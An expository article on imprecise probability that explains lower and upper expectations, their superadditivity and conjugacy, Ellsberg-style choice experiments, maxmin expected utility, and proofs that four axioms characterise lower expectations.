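# Lower expectation and lower probability: what they are, why they are superadditive, and which axioms they obey

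## Expectation with one probability and with many

The expectation of an uncertain quantity is the average of its possible values, weighted by their probabilities. Calculating it requires a probability for every outcome. Lower expectation is used when the evidence does not supply these probabilities. It is the smallest expectation given by any distribution in a set of probability distributions, and the upper expectation is the largest. Similarly, an event's lower and upper probabilities are the smallest and largest probabilities that distributions in the set give it. The study of such operators is called imprecise probability, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) lists uses of it in statistics, engineering, economics, computer science and the psychology of reasoning.

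### Gambles and their expectation

The theory begins with a set of states, the ways the world might turn out, exactly one of which is true. For a single coin toss, the states are heads and tails. A gamble is a function that assigns a real-number payoff to each state. Let X be the gamble that pays 10 dollars on heads and 2 dollars on tails. Payoffs stand for units of value, so an eleventh dollar is worth as much as the first, and the player neither likes nor dislikes risk itself. An event is a set of states, and its indicator gamble pays 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise.

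A probability measure gives every event a number between 0 and 1. It gives the set of all states the number 1, and it gives two events that cannot both happen a joint probability equal to the sum of their separate ones. The expectation of a gamble under such a measure is the sum, over all states, of the state's probability times the payoff there. If the coin lands heads with probability 0.6, then

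E(X) = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8

E(indicator of heads) = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6

As in the second line, the expectation of an indicator gamble is always the probability of its event. Probability is therefore the special case of expectation in which every payoff is 0 or 1.

Ordinary expectation obeys three rules, which Halpern and Pucella, in *Characterizing and Reasoning about Probabilistic and Non-Probabilistic Expectation*, state for any gambles X and Y on a finite set of states:

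- It is additive: E(X + Y) = E(X) + E(Y), where X + Y pays in each state the sum of the two payoffs.
- It is affinely homogeneous: E(aX + b) = aE(X) + b for all real numbers a and b, including negative ones.
- It is monotone: if Y pays at least as much as X in every state, then E(Y) is at least E(X).

For the coin, doubling X and adding a sure 3 dollars gives an expectation of 2 × 6.8 + 3 = 16.6. The expectation of −X, where the player pays the 10 or 2 dollars instead of receiving them, is −6.8.

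Conversely, any function E that assigns a number to every gamble and obeys all three rules is the expectation of exactly one probability measure. To prove this, we define the probability of an event as the value E gives to its indicator gamble. The indicator of the certain event is the constant 1 and the indicator of the impossible event is the constant 0, so affine homogeneity gives these events probabilities 1 and 0. Every other indicator lies between those two constants, so monotonicity puts its value between 0 and 1. If two events cannot both happen, the indicator of "one or the other" is the sum of their indicators, so additivity makes their probabilities add. These probabilities therefore form a probability measure. Its expectation agrees with E on every gamble because each gamble is a weighted sum of indicators. X, for instance, is 10 times the indicator of heads plus 2 times the indicator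 of tails, so E(X) must be 10 times the probability of heads plus 2 times the probability of tails, which is the usual formula. No other measure has E as its expectation, because two different measures assign different probabilities to some event and therefore different expectations to its indicator.

Halpern and Pucella describe the result as well known. It shows that when there is only one measure, the probabilities of all events determine the expectations of all gambles, and vice versa.

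Most of the rules for ordinary expectation depend on additivity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix* lists only two conditions, from which the other rules follow: E is additive, and E(X) is never below the smallest payoff of X. Additivity makes the constant 0 worth 0, and since X and −X sum to that constant, E(−X) = −E(X). Applying the second condition to −X then shows that E(X) is never above the largest payoff of X, so a constant gamble is worth exactly its constant. If Y pays at least as much as X everywhere, then Y − X never pays less than 0, so its value is at least 0 and E(Y) is at least E(X), which is monotonicity. Repeated addition gives the rule for multiplying by whole numbers and fractions, and monotonicity extends it to irrational numbers. A theory that gives up additivity therefore needs another basis for several of these rules.

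### A coin of unknown bias

The well-known arguments that probability is the only rational way to represent uncertainty, including those of Ramsey, de Finetti, Savage and Cox, all rest on assumptions. Halpern and Pucella suggest that perhaps the most controversial is that a single number can completely characterise the uncertainty of an event. The encyclopedia's entry challenges this assumption with a climate example. If 0.75 is the right degree of belief that the global mean surface temperature will have risen by more than four degrees by 2080, why not 0.75001?

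Halpern's *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty* compares a coin known to be fair with a coin whose probability of heads is unknown. The fair coin lands heads with probability 1/2. For the other coin, the principle of indifference, which treats outcomes alike when there is no reason to favour any of them, also gives 1/2. Two very different states of knowledge therefore lead to the same number.

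The philosopher Henry Kyburg pointed out a problem with this. If the probability of heads is 1/2 and successive tosses are independent, then the probability of getting between 498,000 and 502,000 heads in 1,000,000 tosses is greater than .999, because the expected number of heads is 500,000, the standard deviation is 500, and the interval extends four standard deviations to either side. This prediction is sound for a coin known to be fair, but absurd for a coin about which the person knows nothing, since that coin might have two heads.

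Someone who prefers a single probability measure can avoid the absurd prediction by dropping the independence assumption. De Finetti had shown in 1937 how to treat tosses whose order does not matter as a mixture of coins with different biases. If the person spreads belief evenly over all biases from 0 to 1, the first toss still has probability 1/2, but every number of heads from 0 to 1,000,000 is now equally likely, and Kyburg's interval gets a probability of about 0.4 per cent. This commits the person to another firm opinion, though. They are now 90 per cent sure that the bias lies between 0.05 and 0.95, and nothing about an unexamined coin supports that figure over 80 or 99. Kyburg's example therefore shows that the number 1/2 for the next toss leaves out something that matters for later bets, and that filling the gap takes further numbers for which there is equally little evidence, but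 it does not refute the use of one measure.

Halpern's alternative is to keep every measure that the evidence allows. For the coin of unknown bias, the set contains one measure for each number a between 0 and 1, with heads having probability a and tails 1 − a. When each measure is extended to a million independent tosses, Kyburg's interval no longer has a single probability. Its probability is 0 under the measure for a coin that always lands heads, and above .999 under the measure for a fair coin.

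### Lower and upper values

A set of probabilities, or credal set, contains all the probability measures that a person treats as possible. The philosopher Isaac Levi coined the term "credal set". The encyclopedia compares the set to a committee in which each measure is one member's opinion. Many authors also require the set to be closed and convex, so that it contains its limit points and every weighted average of its members.

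Each measure in the set gives a gamble an expectation, so the whole set gives it a range of expectations. The lower expectation of the gamble is the infimum of that range, and the upper expectation is the supremum. The infimum is the largest number that no expectation in the range falls below. It equals the minimum when there is one, and it still exists when there is not. For example, if we know only that a coin's probability of heads is strictly greater than 0.4, no measure in the set gives heads a probability of exactly 0.4, but the infimum is still 0.4. The lower probability of an event is the lower expectation of its indicator gamble, and the upper probability is the upper expectation of that gamble.

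L denotes the lower expectation and U the upper. If heads has probability a, the gamble X from above has expectation 10a + 2(1 − a) = 2 + 8a. When the coin's bias is completely unknown, a ranges from 0 to 1, so L(X) = 2 and U(X) = 10, the worst and best payoffs. Heads has lower probability 0 and upper probability 1. Halpern interprets the gap between an event's upper and lower probability as a measure of ignorance about it. The gap for heads is 1 here, the largest possible, and 0 for the fair coin. If the gap is zero for every event, the set contains a single measure and the theory reduces to ordinary probability.

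Evidence can also narrow the range of possible probabilities without singling one out. Suppose a reliable source reports only that the coin's probability of heads is between 2/3 and 1. Then L(X) = 2 + 8 × 2/3, or about 7.33, and U(X) = 10. The lower and upper probabilities are 2/3 and 1 for heads, and 0 and 1/3 for tails.

Those last four numbers fit together, and the fit is general. Lower and upper expectations are conjugate:

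U(X) = −L(−X)

The upper expectation of X is minus the lower expectation of −X, because changing the sign of every number in a range turns its top into its bottom. This relation is called conjugacy. In the example, −X has expectation −2 − 8a, whose lowest value over the set is −10, so the upper expectation of X is 10. For events, conjugacy means that the upper probability of an event is 1 minus the lower probability that it fails to happen. Heads has upper probability 1 because tails has lower probability 0, and tails has upper probability 1/3 because heads has lower probability 2/3. It is therefore enough to study one of the two operators. Ordinary expectation satisfies E(−X) = −E(X), but here a minus sign exchanges the lower value for the upper one, so homogeneity can hold only for factors of zero or more.

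Much of the literature, including Miranda's *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*, calls the lower expectation a "lower prevision", after de Finetti's word for an expectation understood as a price. Wheeler says explicitly in *A Gentle Approach to Imprecise Probability* that lower previsions and lower expectations are the same.

### Where the idea came from

Non-additive probabilities are nearly as old as probability theory. Vicig and Seidenfeld (2011), in *Bruno de Finetti and Imprecision*, find them in a part of Jacob Bernoulli's *Ars Conjectandi* (1713) that later readers mostly ignored. John Maynard Keynes argued in his *Treatise on Probability* (1921) that between some pairs of probabilities "no comparison of magnitude is possible" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix*). Vicig and Seidenfeld report that de Finetti regarded numerical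 upper and lower probabilities as a follow-up to Keynes's ideas and named B. O. Koopman and I. J. Good among those who had worked on the subject. In 1961 the statistician C. A. B. Smith connected such numbers to betting by taking de Finetti's account of probability as a person's fair price for a bet and allowing the buying and selling prices to differ. Peter Williams turned this into a general theory in a 1975 technical report, which a journal published only in 2007. Halpern and Pucella credit Peter Huber's 1981 book with the theorem that characterises lower expectations by a short list of rules. Peter Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) gathered and extended these results and did much to give the field its name.

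De Finetti remained sceptical. He and Leonard Savage answered Smith in a 1962 paper by comparing a probability to the area of a triangle. Someone who knows only the lengths of the longest and shortest sides can put bounds on the area, but the area itself is determinate. On this view, an interval of probabilities means that someone's opinion is not yet fully known, perhaps even to that person. The analogy suits the coin quite well, since a physical coin presumably has a definite bias, but it suits Levi's cases less well, because Levi held that a person can look carefully at the evidence and judge that no number is warranted. The arithmetic is the same on either reading, because the infimum over a set does not depend on whether one member is the correct one.

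In 1931, de Finetti questioned how useful probability ranges are. If the probability that a doctor visits a patient is between 0.80 and 0.95, and the probability that the doctor can heal the patient, given a visit, is between 0.25 and 0.40, then the probability of a visit and a cure is between 0.20 and 0.38. De Finetti thought such a range added little to common sense. Vicig and Seidenfeld grant that inferences from imprecise inputs may be very imprecise. This is a real drawback, but a single figure would require more exact inputs than the ones given.

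### What happens to additivity

Return to the coin of wholly unknown bias, and add a second gamble Y that pays 2 dollars on heads and 10 on tails.

| Gamble | Heads | Tails | Lower expectation | Upper expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Y | 2 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| X + Y | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Together, the two gambles pay 12 dollars whatever happens, so their sum has an expectation of 12 under every measure in the set. Their separate lower expectations add up to only 4, because the measure that is worst for X gives tails probability 1, the measure that is worst for Y gives heads probability 1, and no measure does both. Their separate upper expectations add up to 20, which overstates the combined value.

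Additivity therefore fails, so the short derivation of the other rules of ordinary expectation no longer works. Which rules replace additivity, and are they strong enough to let us recover a set of probabilities from the operator, as the old rules let us recover a single measure?

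## A bag of marbles with an unknown mix of colours

The rules that replace additivity have short proofs from the definition of lower expectation, and a small example is enough to check them. Halpern uses a bag of 100 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 70 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Drawing one marble gives three possible states: red, blue and yellow. Every measure that fits this information gives red a probability of 0.3, blue a probability of a, and yellow a probability of 0.7 − a, where a can be any number from 0 to 0.7.

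A real bag holds whole marbles, so only 71 values of a are possible. Including the numbers between them makes the set convex without changing any lower or upper value, because the expectation of any gamble is linear in a and so has its minimum and maximum at the endpoints, a = 0 and a = 0.7.

| Event | Probability | Lower probability | Upper probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
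| Blue | a | 0 | 0.7 |
| Yellow | 0.7 − a | 0 | 0.7 |
| Red or blue | 0.3 + a | 0.3 | 1 |
| Red or yellow | 1 − a | 0.3 | 1 |
| Blue or yellow | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Drawing a red marble is uncertain, but its probability is known exactly. The same is true of "blue or yellow", even though blue and yellow each have a gap of 0.7 between their lower and upper probabilities. The table also illustrates conjugacy, since the upper probability of blue, 0.7, is 1 minus the lower probability of "red or yellow".

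Other gambles are just as easy. If a gamble pays r on red, b on blue and y on yellow, its expectation is 0.3r + ab + (0.7 − a)y. Changing a only moves weight between b and y, so the worst measure puts all 0.7 on the smaller of the two payoffs:

L = 0.3r + 0.7 × min(b, y)

U = 0.3r + 0.7 × max(b, y)

Let Z be the gamble that pays 10 dollars on red, 4 on blue and 1 on yellow. Then L(Z) = 3 + 0.7 = 3.7 and U(Z) = 3 + 2.8 = 5.8.

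### Four rules and their proofs

Lower expectation is superadditive, meaning that L(X + Y) is at least L(X) + L(Y). To prove this, take any measure p in the set and write E_p for its expectation. Ordinary expectation is additive, so E_p(X + Y) = E_p(X) + E_p(Y). The terms on the right are at least L(X) and L(Y), because no measure in the set gives a gamble an expectation below its lower expectation. So L(X) + L(Y) is a lower bound on E_p(X + Y) for every p in the set. L(X + Y) is the greatest such lower bound, so it is at least L(X) + L(Y). In the bag, a bet that pays 1 dollar on blue has lower expectation 0, and so does the same bet on yellow, but the two bets together have lower expectation 0.7.

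The lower expectation is also positively homogeneous, which means that L(cX) = cL(X) for every c ≥ 0. Multiplying X by c multiplies each E_p(X) by c. Because c is not negative, this keeps the expectations in order, so their lower bound is multiplied by c too. For example, doubling Z gives payoffs of 20, 8 and 2 and a lower expectation of 6 + 1.4 = 7.4, which is twice 3.7.

Constant additivity has a similar proof. A sure extra payment of k raises every E_p(X) by k, so L(X + k) = L(X) + k. Adding five dollars to Z gives payoffs of 15, 9 and 6, and a lower expectation of 4.5 + 4.2 = 8.7.

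Lower expectation is also monotone. If Y pays at least as much as X in every state, then E_p(Y) ≥ E_p(X) ≥ L(X) for every p, so L(Y) ≥ L(X). Raising the yellow payoff of Z from 1 to 2 lifts its lower expectation from 3.7 to 4.4. But raising the blue payoff from 4 to 6 leaves it at 3.7, because the worst measure for Z gives blue probability 0. Improving a gamble in one state and leaving the others unchanged therefore doesn't always raise its lower expectation.

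Halpern and Pucella list these four properties, which every lower expectation has. Conversely, any operator with all four is the lower expectation of some set of probabilities.

Homogeneity holds for non-negative factors but can fail for negative ones. Let B be the bet that pays 1 dollar on blue, so that −B is the gamble on which the player pays 1 dollar if the marble is blue. L(B) = 0, because the worst bag for someone who collects on blue has no blue marbles. L(−B) is −0.7 rather than −L(B) = 0, because the worst bag for someone who pays on blue has 70 blue marbles. This value equals −U(B), as conjugacy requires.

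### When the parts add up exactly

For red and blue, superadditivity is an equality, since "red or blue" has lower probability 0.3 = 0.3 + 0. A bag with no blue marbles is the worst case for the bet on blue. It is also a worst case for the bet on red, since every measure gives red the same probability. Whenever one measure p is worst for both gambles X and Y, E_p(X + Y) = L(X) + L(Y). L(X + Y) then cannot be higher than this sum, and by superadditivity it cannot be lower. The converse holds if the set of measures is closed, as it is here. Some measure is then worst for X + Y, and if L(X + Y) = L(X) + L(Y), that measure must also be worst for X and for Y separately. Some lower expectations, though not all, are additive for every pair of comonotonic gambles, which are gambles that never move in opposite directions between two states.

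The bets on blue and yellow have their worst measures at opposite ends of the set. The difference between L(X + Y) and L(X) + L(Y) measures hedging, that is, how far each gamble makes up for the other's bad case. If X pays more on blue than on yellow, and Y pays more on yellow than on blue, the difference is 0.7 times the smaller of the two spreads between the blue and yellow payoffs. For the two 1-dollar bets, both spreads are 1 and the difference is 0.7. If the bet on yellow pays only 40 cents, the difference falls to 0.28, because the smaller bet can make up for only part of the loss on the larger one.

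There is also a limit on how much hedging can achieve:

L(X + Y) ≤ L(X) + U(Y) ≤ U(X + Y)

Since X = (X + Y) + (−Y), superadditivity gives L(X) ≥ L(X + Y) + L(−Y). By conjugacy, L(−Y) = −U(Y), so L(X + Y) ≤ L(X) + U(Y), which is the left-hand inequality. Applying this inequality to the gambles −Y and −X gives L(−X − Y) ≤ L(−Y) + U(−X) = −U(Y) − L(X). Multiplying by −1 and using conjugacy again gives the right-hand inequality, L(X) + U(Y) ≤ U(X + Y).

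So adding Y to a gamble can raise its lower expectation by at most U(Y). Adding the bet on yellow to the bet on blue gives this maximum increase, from 0 to 0.7. Without hedging, the inequalities can be strict. If X and Y are both the bet on blue, then L(X + Y) = 0, L(X) + U(Y) = 0.7 and U(X + Y) = 1.4.

Halpern gives the same chain for the lower and upper probabilities of events that cannot both happen, and notes that for events it does not follow from superadditivity and conjugacy. The proof for gambles does not carry over because it uses −Y, and when Y is the indicator of an event, −Y is not an indicator. Superadditivity for all gambles is thus a stronger condition than superadditivity for events.

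### Ellsberg's choices

Economists know this kind of bag from Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). The paper describes situations where many reasonable people "neither wish nor tend to conform" to Savage's axioms, which imply that a person ranks gambles by expected utility under a single probability measure.

In Halpern's version, people choose between 1-dollar bets on red and on blue, and also between 1-dollar bets on "red or yellow" and on "blue or yellow". Many people choose red in the first pair and "blue or yellow" in the second. No single probability measure is consistent with both choices. Preferring red to blue requires red to be more probable than blue, and adding the probability of yellow to both sides makes "red or yellow" more probable than "blue or yellow".

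Lower expectations give the common pattern. A bet on red is worth 0.3 and a bet on blue 0, while "blue or yellow" is worth 0.7 and "red or yellow" only 0.3. Adding yellow raises the value of the blue bet by 0.7 because it hedges that bet, but it doesn't hedge the red bet and adds nothing to its value. No single measure can give this pattern, because under a single measure yellow would add the same amount to both.

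This explanation works only if a person's opinion really is a set of measures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a point by Katie Steele that bears on de Finetti's comparison with the triangle. If the person's real opinion were one measure in the set that they could not state, their choices would still maximise expectation under that measure, and no single measure yields both choices. The encyclopedia also reports a rival explanation from Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein. In ordinary life, a person who offers a bet often has an advantage, so people may avoid the unknown colours because they suspect that someone has rigged the bag. This suspicion is compatible with a single measure.

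### Maxmin expected utility

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, turned the use of lower expectations into a theory of choice, which the Journal of Mathematical Economics published in 1989. They start from a person's ranking of acts. An act assigns to each state a lottery with known odds, and mixing two acts half and half means that a fair coin decides, in each state, which act's lottery the person gets. They state six axioms:

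- Weak order: the person can compare any two acts, and the comparisons are transitive.
- Certainty independence: if f is better than g, then mixing both in the same proportion with an act that is the same in every state keeps f ahead, and the reverse also holds.
- Continuity: if f is better than g and g is better than h, some mixture of f and h is better than g and some other mixture is worse.
- Monotonicity: if f is at least as good as g in every state, then f is at least as good as g.
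- Uncertainty aversion: if f and g are equally good, any mixture of them is at least as good as f.
- Non-degeneracy: the person is not indifferent between all acts.

A person's ranking of acts obeys the first five axioms exactly when there are a utility function and a closed, convex set of probabilities such that the person prefers the act with the higher minimum expected utility over that set. If the ranking also obeys the sixth axiom, the set is unique. This rule is called maxmin expected utility because the person maximizes the minimum expected utility.

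The proof shows that the number representing an act has the four properties. Certainty independence gives positive homogeneity and constant additivity, and monotonicity carries over directly from the preferences. Superadditivity comes from uncertainty aversion. If two acts have equal value, their half-and-half mixture is worth at least as much as either, and so at least the average of the two. If one act is worth less, we add a constant to it until the values match, apply the same argument, and then remove the constant.

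Savage-style theories use a stronger independence axiom, which allows mixing with any act, not just constant ones. Gilboa and Schmeidler remark that this stronger axiom ignores hedging. To someone who uses lower expectations, the bets on blue and yellow are equally good, each worth 0. Under the stronger axiom, a coin toss between them would also be worth 0. But the coin toss wins with probability one half whenever the marble is not red, so its chance of winning, and therefore its lower expectation, is 0.35 whatever the mix.

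The same calculation raises a difficulty for Ellsberg's example, as Howard Raiffa pointed out in 1961. Tossing a coin to choose between blue and yellow is worth 0.35, while betting on red is worth 0.3. A maxmin chooser who has a coin and can pick any colour should therefore never bet on red in this bag. Experiments that let subjects choose between the unknown colours may expose them less to the unknown mix than the designers intended.

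### What people choose in experiments

The evidence that people prefer red to blue in this bag is mixed, although Halpern writes that they "invariably" do. Oechssler and Roomets (2014), in *A Test of Mechanical Ambiguity*, collected 40 experiments on Ellsberg's problems. The share of subjects who avoided the unknown odds ranged from 8 to 93 per cent, with a mean of 56.6 per cent. The mean was 51.2 per cent in the studies that checked for a strict preference, so that indifferent subjects did not count.

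They then ran their own test with 30 marbles, 9 of them green, the same 30 per cent as in Halpern's bag. Someone who thinks the other two colours are equally likely gives each a probability of 0.35, and so has a reason to bet against green. Each student made one choice, between green and another colour that the experimenters assigned, which ruled out a mental coin toss. To deal with suspicion, they had students hammer nails into the board of a Galton box, a device in which balls bounce off nails into bins. The paths of 21 rubber balls determined the numbers of blue and yellow marbles, so even the experimenters could not know the mix in advance.

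With the machine, 45.5 per cent of 121 students bet on green. In a control group of 53 students, who heard only that the mix was unknown, 37.7 per cent did so, a difference that chance could explain. If suspicion were the main reason for betting on the known colour, the machine should have reduced the share, but it did not. Not all of these bets reflect a dislike of unknown odds. Of the 55 students who bet on green with the machine, 25 said that green was safer, and 20 gave other answers, mostly that they had chosen at random or by intuition.

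A more demanding test uses many choices per person. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 154 subjects repeatedly divided a budget among three assets, each of which paid out in one state. Subjects knew that one state had probability 1/3 and that the other two shared the remaining 2/3 in an unknown way. The researchers measured how well each model fitted a subject by how much the budgets would have to shrink before the model could account for all the subject's choices. A single uniform probability fitted better for 44.8 per cent of subjects, and a model that weights the worst and best cases, of which maxmin is one version, fitted better for 42.9 per cent.

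The best-fitting weight on the worst case was usually just above one half. At one half the model reduces to expected utility with a single measure, while full maxmin over the whole set needs a weight of 1. In the 30/70 bag, a person with weight w on the worst case values the bet on blue at (1 − w) × 0.7, which is less than 0.3 only if w is greater than about 0.57. Maxmin with a narrower set of measures also gives this kind of mild aversion. If a ranges only from 0.3 to 0.4, the lower probability of blue is 0.3 and the bet on red has no advantage. The data suggest that the subjects who behave like maxmin choosers mostly use much less than the full range of possible mixes.

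Other experiments contradict maxmin more directly. The economist Mark Machina devised choice problems similar to Ellsberg's to challenge Choquet expected utility, a related model based on non-additive probabilities. L'Haridon and Placido (2010) found in *Betting on Machina's reflection example* that over 70 per cent of their subjects made choices that violate a principle of that model. Baillon, L'Haridon and Placido (2011) showed in *Ambiguity models and the Machina paradoxes* that Machina's examples also falsify maxmin expected utility and three other popular models.

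Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2022), in *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion*, tested monotonicity, a property of maxmin and most alternative models. One urn held 49 white and 51 red balls, and another held 100 green or yellow balls in an unknown mix. Before seeing two draws, with replacement, from the unknown urn, subjects had to decide whether they would bet on white, green or yellow after each possible result. A winning bet paid 10 dollars, and a losing one paid nothing.

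Suppose the two draws show one green ball and one yellow. A bet on white wins with probability 0.49. A plan to bet on whichever colour came first wins half the time, because "green then yellow" and "yellow then green" are equally likely whatever the mix. This plan is better for every mix that contains both colours, so no monotone rule permits a plan that bets on white after both orders. Yet 18 of the 27 subjects chose plans that another plan beats in this way, and 13 of them bet on the colour they had seen twice and on white after a mixed pair. The sample is small, so the 95 per cent interval for the share of subjects who chose such plans runs from 46 to 83 per cent. Of the 17 subjects who bet on white after both orders, 15 said that they would also have bet on white without any draws, which suggests that the same motive operates in Ellsberg's original problem.

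The task is complicated, and some subjects may have missed the better plan. Jabarian and Lazarus (2023), in *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox*, used a simpler one with 708 American adults. A player draws two balls, with replacement, from an urn of red and blue balls and wins 3 dollars if the colours match. With 50 balls of each colour the chance of winning is one half. With any other mix it is higher: 60 red and 40 blue give 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. An urn of unknown mix is therefore never worse than the even urn, and strictly preferring the even urn violates monotonicity. About half of the subjects nevertheless had that preference (55 per cent according to the paper's abstract, 45 per cent according to its introduction). Subjects valued the gamble with the even urn 8.5 per cent more highly. When choosing between two unknown urns, subjects preferred the more lopsided one, so many of them apparently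 understood that imbalance improves the odds. Aversion to the worst case cannot explain why they still avoided the unknown urn, because the worst case for that urn is an even mix.

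## Rebuilding the set of probabilities from the operator

For the bag of marbles, the set of measures came first and the lower expectation followed from it. Suppose instead that we have only an operator, a rule that gives every gamble a number, and want to know whether any set of measures could have produced it. There are three states, and the rule is

E(X) = 0.8 × average(X) + 0.2 × minimum(X)

Average(X) is the ordinary average of the three payoffs, and minimum(X) is the smallest of them. A gamble that pays 1, 2 and 3 in the three states, written (1, 2, 3), is worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. E is the operator, and E_p, as before, is expectation under a measure p.

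The operator obeys the four rules for lower expectations. The average obeys them because it is an ordinary expectation. The minimum is monotone, positively homogeneous and constant additive. It is also superadditive, because in the state where X + Y pays least, X and Y each pay at least their minimum. The weighted sum of the two parts is constant additive because the weights sum to 1, and it keeps the other three rules because the weights are nonnegative. *Improved linear programming methods for checking avoiding sure loss* (2018) quotes the general result from Walley's 1991 book that a weighted average of two lower expectations is a lower expectation. As an example of superadditivity, the gambles (1, 2, 3) and (3, 2, 1) are worth 1.8 each, while their sum pays 4 in every state and is worth 4.

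The set consists of every probability measure p for which E_p(X) is at least E(X) for all gambles X. A bet that pays 1 in the first state and nothing elsewhere has lower expectation 0.8 × 1/3 = 4/15, so p must give the first state probability at least 4/15. The same holds for the other two states.

These three conditions are also sufficient. If every state has probability at least 4/15, subtracting 4/15 from each leaves a total of 1/5, and dividing the remainders by 1/5 gives a measure q. So p is 0.8 times the uniform measure plus 0.2 times q, and E_p(X) = 0.8 × average(X) + 0.2 × E_q(X). Since E_q(X) is never below the smallest payoff, E_p(X) is never below E(X).

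The remaining measures form a triangle. At each corner, one state has probability 7/15 and the other two have 4/15. Expectation is linear in p, so its lowest value over the triangle occurs at a corner.

| Corner | Expectation of (1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|
| (7/15, 4/15, 4/15) | 27/15 = 1.8 |
| (4/15, 7/15, 4/15) | 30/15 = 2.0 |
| (4/15, 4/15, 7/15) | 33/15 = 2.2 |

The lowest value is 1.8, which matches the formula. For any gamble X, the corner with the lowest expectation puts the movable 3/15 of probability on the state with the smallest payoff, which gives the term 0.2 × minimum(X).

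### The contamination model

Statisticians call this set Huber's contamination model. Martin (2022), in *Details from the Week 03a example*, defines it as all measures of the form (1 − ε)P₀ + εQ, where P₀ is a fixed measure, ε is between 0 and 1, and Q can be any measure. The model suits data that mostly follow a known distribution, with a share ε that may come from any other source, such as recording errors. In the example, P₀ is uniform and ε is 0.2. *Robustness Analysis of Bayesian Networks with Local Convex Sets of Distributions* (2013) describes the same set by its corners, each of which puts the whole share ε on a single state. Researchers in imprecise probability also call the operator a linear-vacuous mixture. The "vacuous" part is the minimum, which is the lower expectation over all measures and so expresses no information.

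The size of ε can be set from data. *An Imprecise SHAP as a Tool for Explaining the Class Probability Distributions* (2021), which deals with classifiers trained on few examples, links ε to the imprecise Dirichlet model, another of Walley's proposals. After n observations, a state that occurred k times has lower probability k/(n + s) and upper probability (k + s)/(n + s). The constant s controls how fast the two bounds converge, and ε equals s/(n + s). With s = 3 and 12 observations, four of each state, the bounds are 4/15 and 7/15, the same as those of the triangle. With 120 observations, 40 of each state, they narrow to about 0.325 and 0.350.

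### The theorem and its proof

Recovering a set from the operator also works beyond this example. By Huber's 1981 theorem, an operator E on the gambles over a finite set of states is the lower expectation of some set of measures if it is superadditive, positively homogeneous, constant additive and monotone. Walley's 1991 book proves an equivalent result, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the envelope theorem.

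The set M again consists of all measures p with E_p(X) ≥ E(X) for every gamble X, so E is a lower bound on the expectations under M. It remains to show that for each gamble X₀, some p in M has E_p(X₀) = E(X₀).

1. Let K be the collection of gambles that E values at 0 or more. Superadditivity and positive homogeneity ensure that sums and non-negative multiples of gambles in K stay in K. So K is a convex cone, and it contains the zero gamble.
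2. Subtract the sure amount E(X₀) from X₀ and call the result Y₀. By constant additivity, E(Y₀) = 0, so Y₀ belongs to K. Subtracting any further sure amount, however small, makes the value negative and takes the gamble out of K. Y₀ therefore lies on the boundary of K.
3. The supporting hyperplane theorem, a standard result of geometry, provides a flat surface through any boundary point of a convex set with the whole set on one side. In terms of payoffs, there are weights, one for each state and not all zero, such that no gamble in K has a smaller weighted sum of payoffs than Y₀. K contains the zero gamble, so the weighted sum of Y₀ is at most 0. K also contains 2Y₀, so it is at least 0. Hence it equals 0, and every gamble in K has a weighted sum of at least 0.
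4. A bet that pays 1 in a single state never pays less than the zero gamble. By monotonicity its value is at least 0, so it belongs to K, and its weighted sum, which is just the weight of that state, cannot be negative. Dividing all the weights by their total turns them into a probability measure p.
5. Take any gamble X and subtract E(X) from it. By constant additivity the result has value 0 and belongs to K, so E_p(X) − E(X) ≥ 0. This puts p in M. For X₀, step 3 gives exactly 0, so E_p(X₀) = E(X₀), which completes the proof.

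In the example, K is a three-sided pyramid with its tip at the zero gamble. One side consists of gambles with 7x₁ + 4x₂ + 4x₃ = 0, where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the payoffs. On the other two sides, the 7 multiplies x₂ or x₃ instead. For X₀ = (1, 2, 3), the shifted gamble Y₀ = (−0.8, 0.2, 1.2) satisfies the first equation, since −5.6 + 0.8 + 4.8 = 0. Dividing the weights 7, 4 and 4 by 15 gives the first corner of the triangle. The gamble (1, 1, 3) has two worst states, and its shifted version lies on an edge of the pyramid, where K has many supporting surfaces. Every measure on one side of the triangle therefore gives this gamble its lowest expectation, 23/15.

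### Walley's shorter list

Walley (1999), in *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability*, uses three axioms instead of four:

- E(X) is at least the smallest payoff of X.
- E(cX) = cE(X) for every c > 0.
- E(X + Y) ≥ E(X) + E(Y).

The longer list implies the first of these axioms. X pays at least its smallest payoff, min X, in every state, so E(X) ≥ E(min X) by monotonicity. Constant additivity and E(0) = 0 give E(min X) = min X, so E(X) ≥ min X.

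In the other direction, we have to derive constant additivity and monotonicity. Doubling the zero gamble leaves it unchanged, so positive homogeneity gives E(0) = 2E(0), and therefore E(0) = 0. For a constant k, the lower bound gives E(k) ≥ k and E(−k) ≥ −k. By superadditivity, E(k) + E(−k) ≤ E(0) = 0, so E(k) ≤ −E(−k) ≤ k. Therefore E(k) = k.

For a gamble X and a constant k, superadditivity gives E(X + k) ≥ E(X) + k. Applying it again to X + k and the constant −k gives E(X) ≥ E(X + k) − k. Together, the two inequalities give constant additivity, E(X + k) = E(X) + k. For monotonicity, suppose that Y pays at least as much as X in every state. Then Y − X never pays less than 0, so E(Y − X) ≥ 0, and superadditivity gives E(Y) ≥ E(X) + E(Y − X) ≥ E(X).

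Homogeneity has to stay on the list. Additivity and the lower bound imply it for ordinary expectation, but superadditivity gives only E(2X) ≥ 2E(X).

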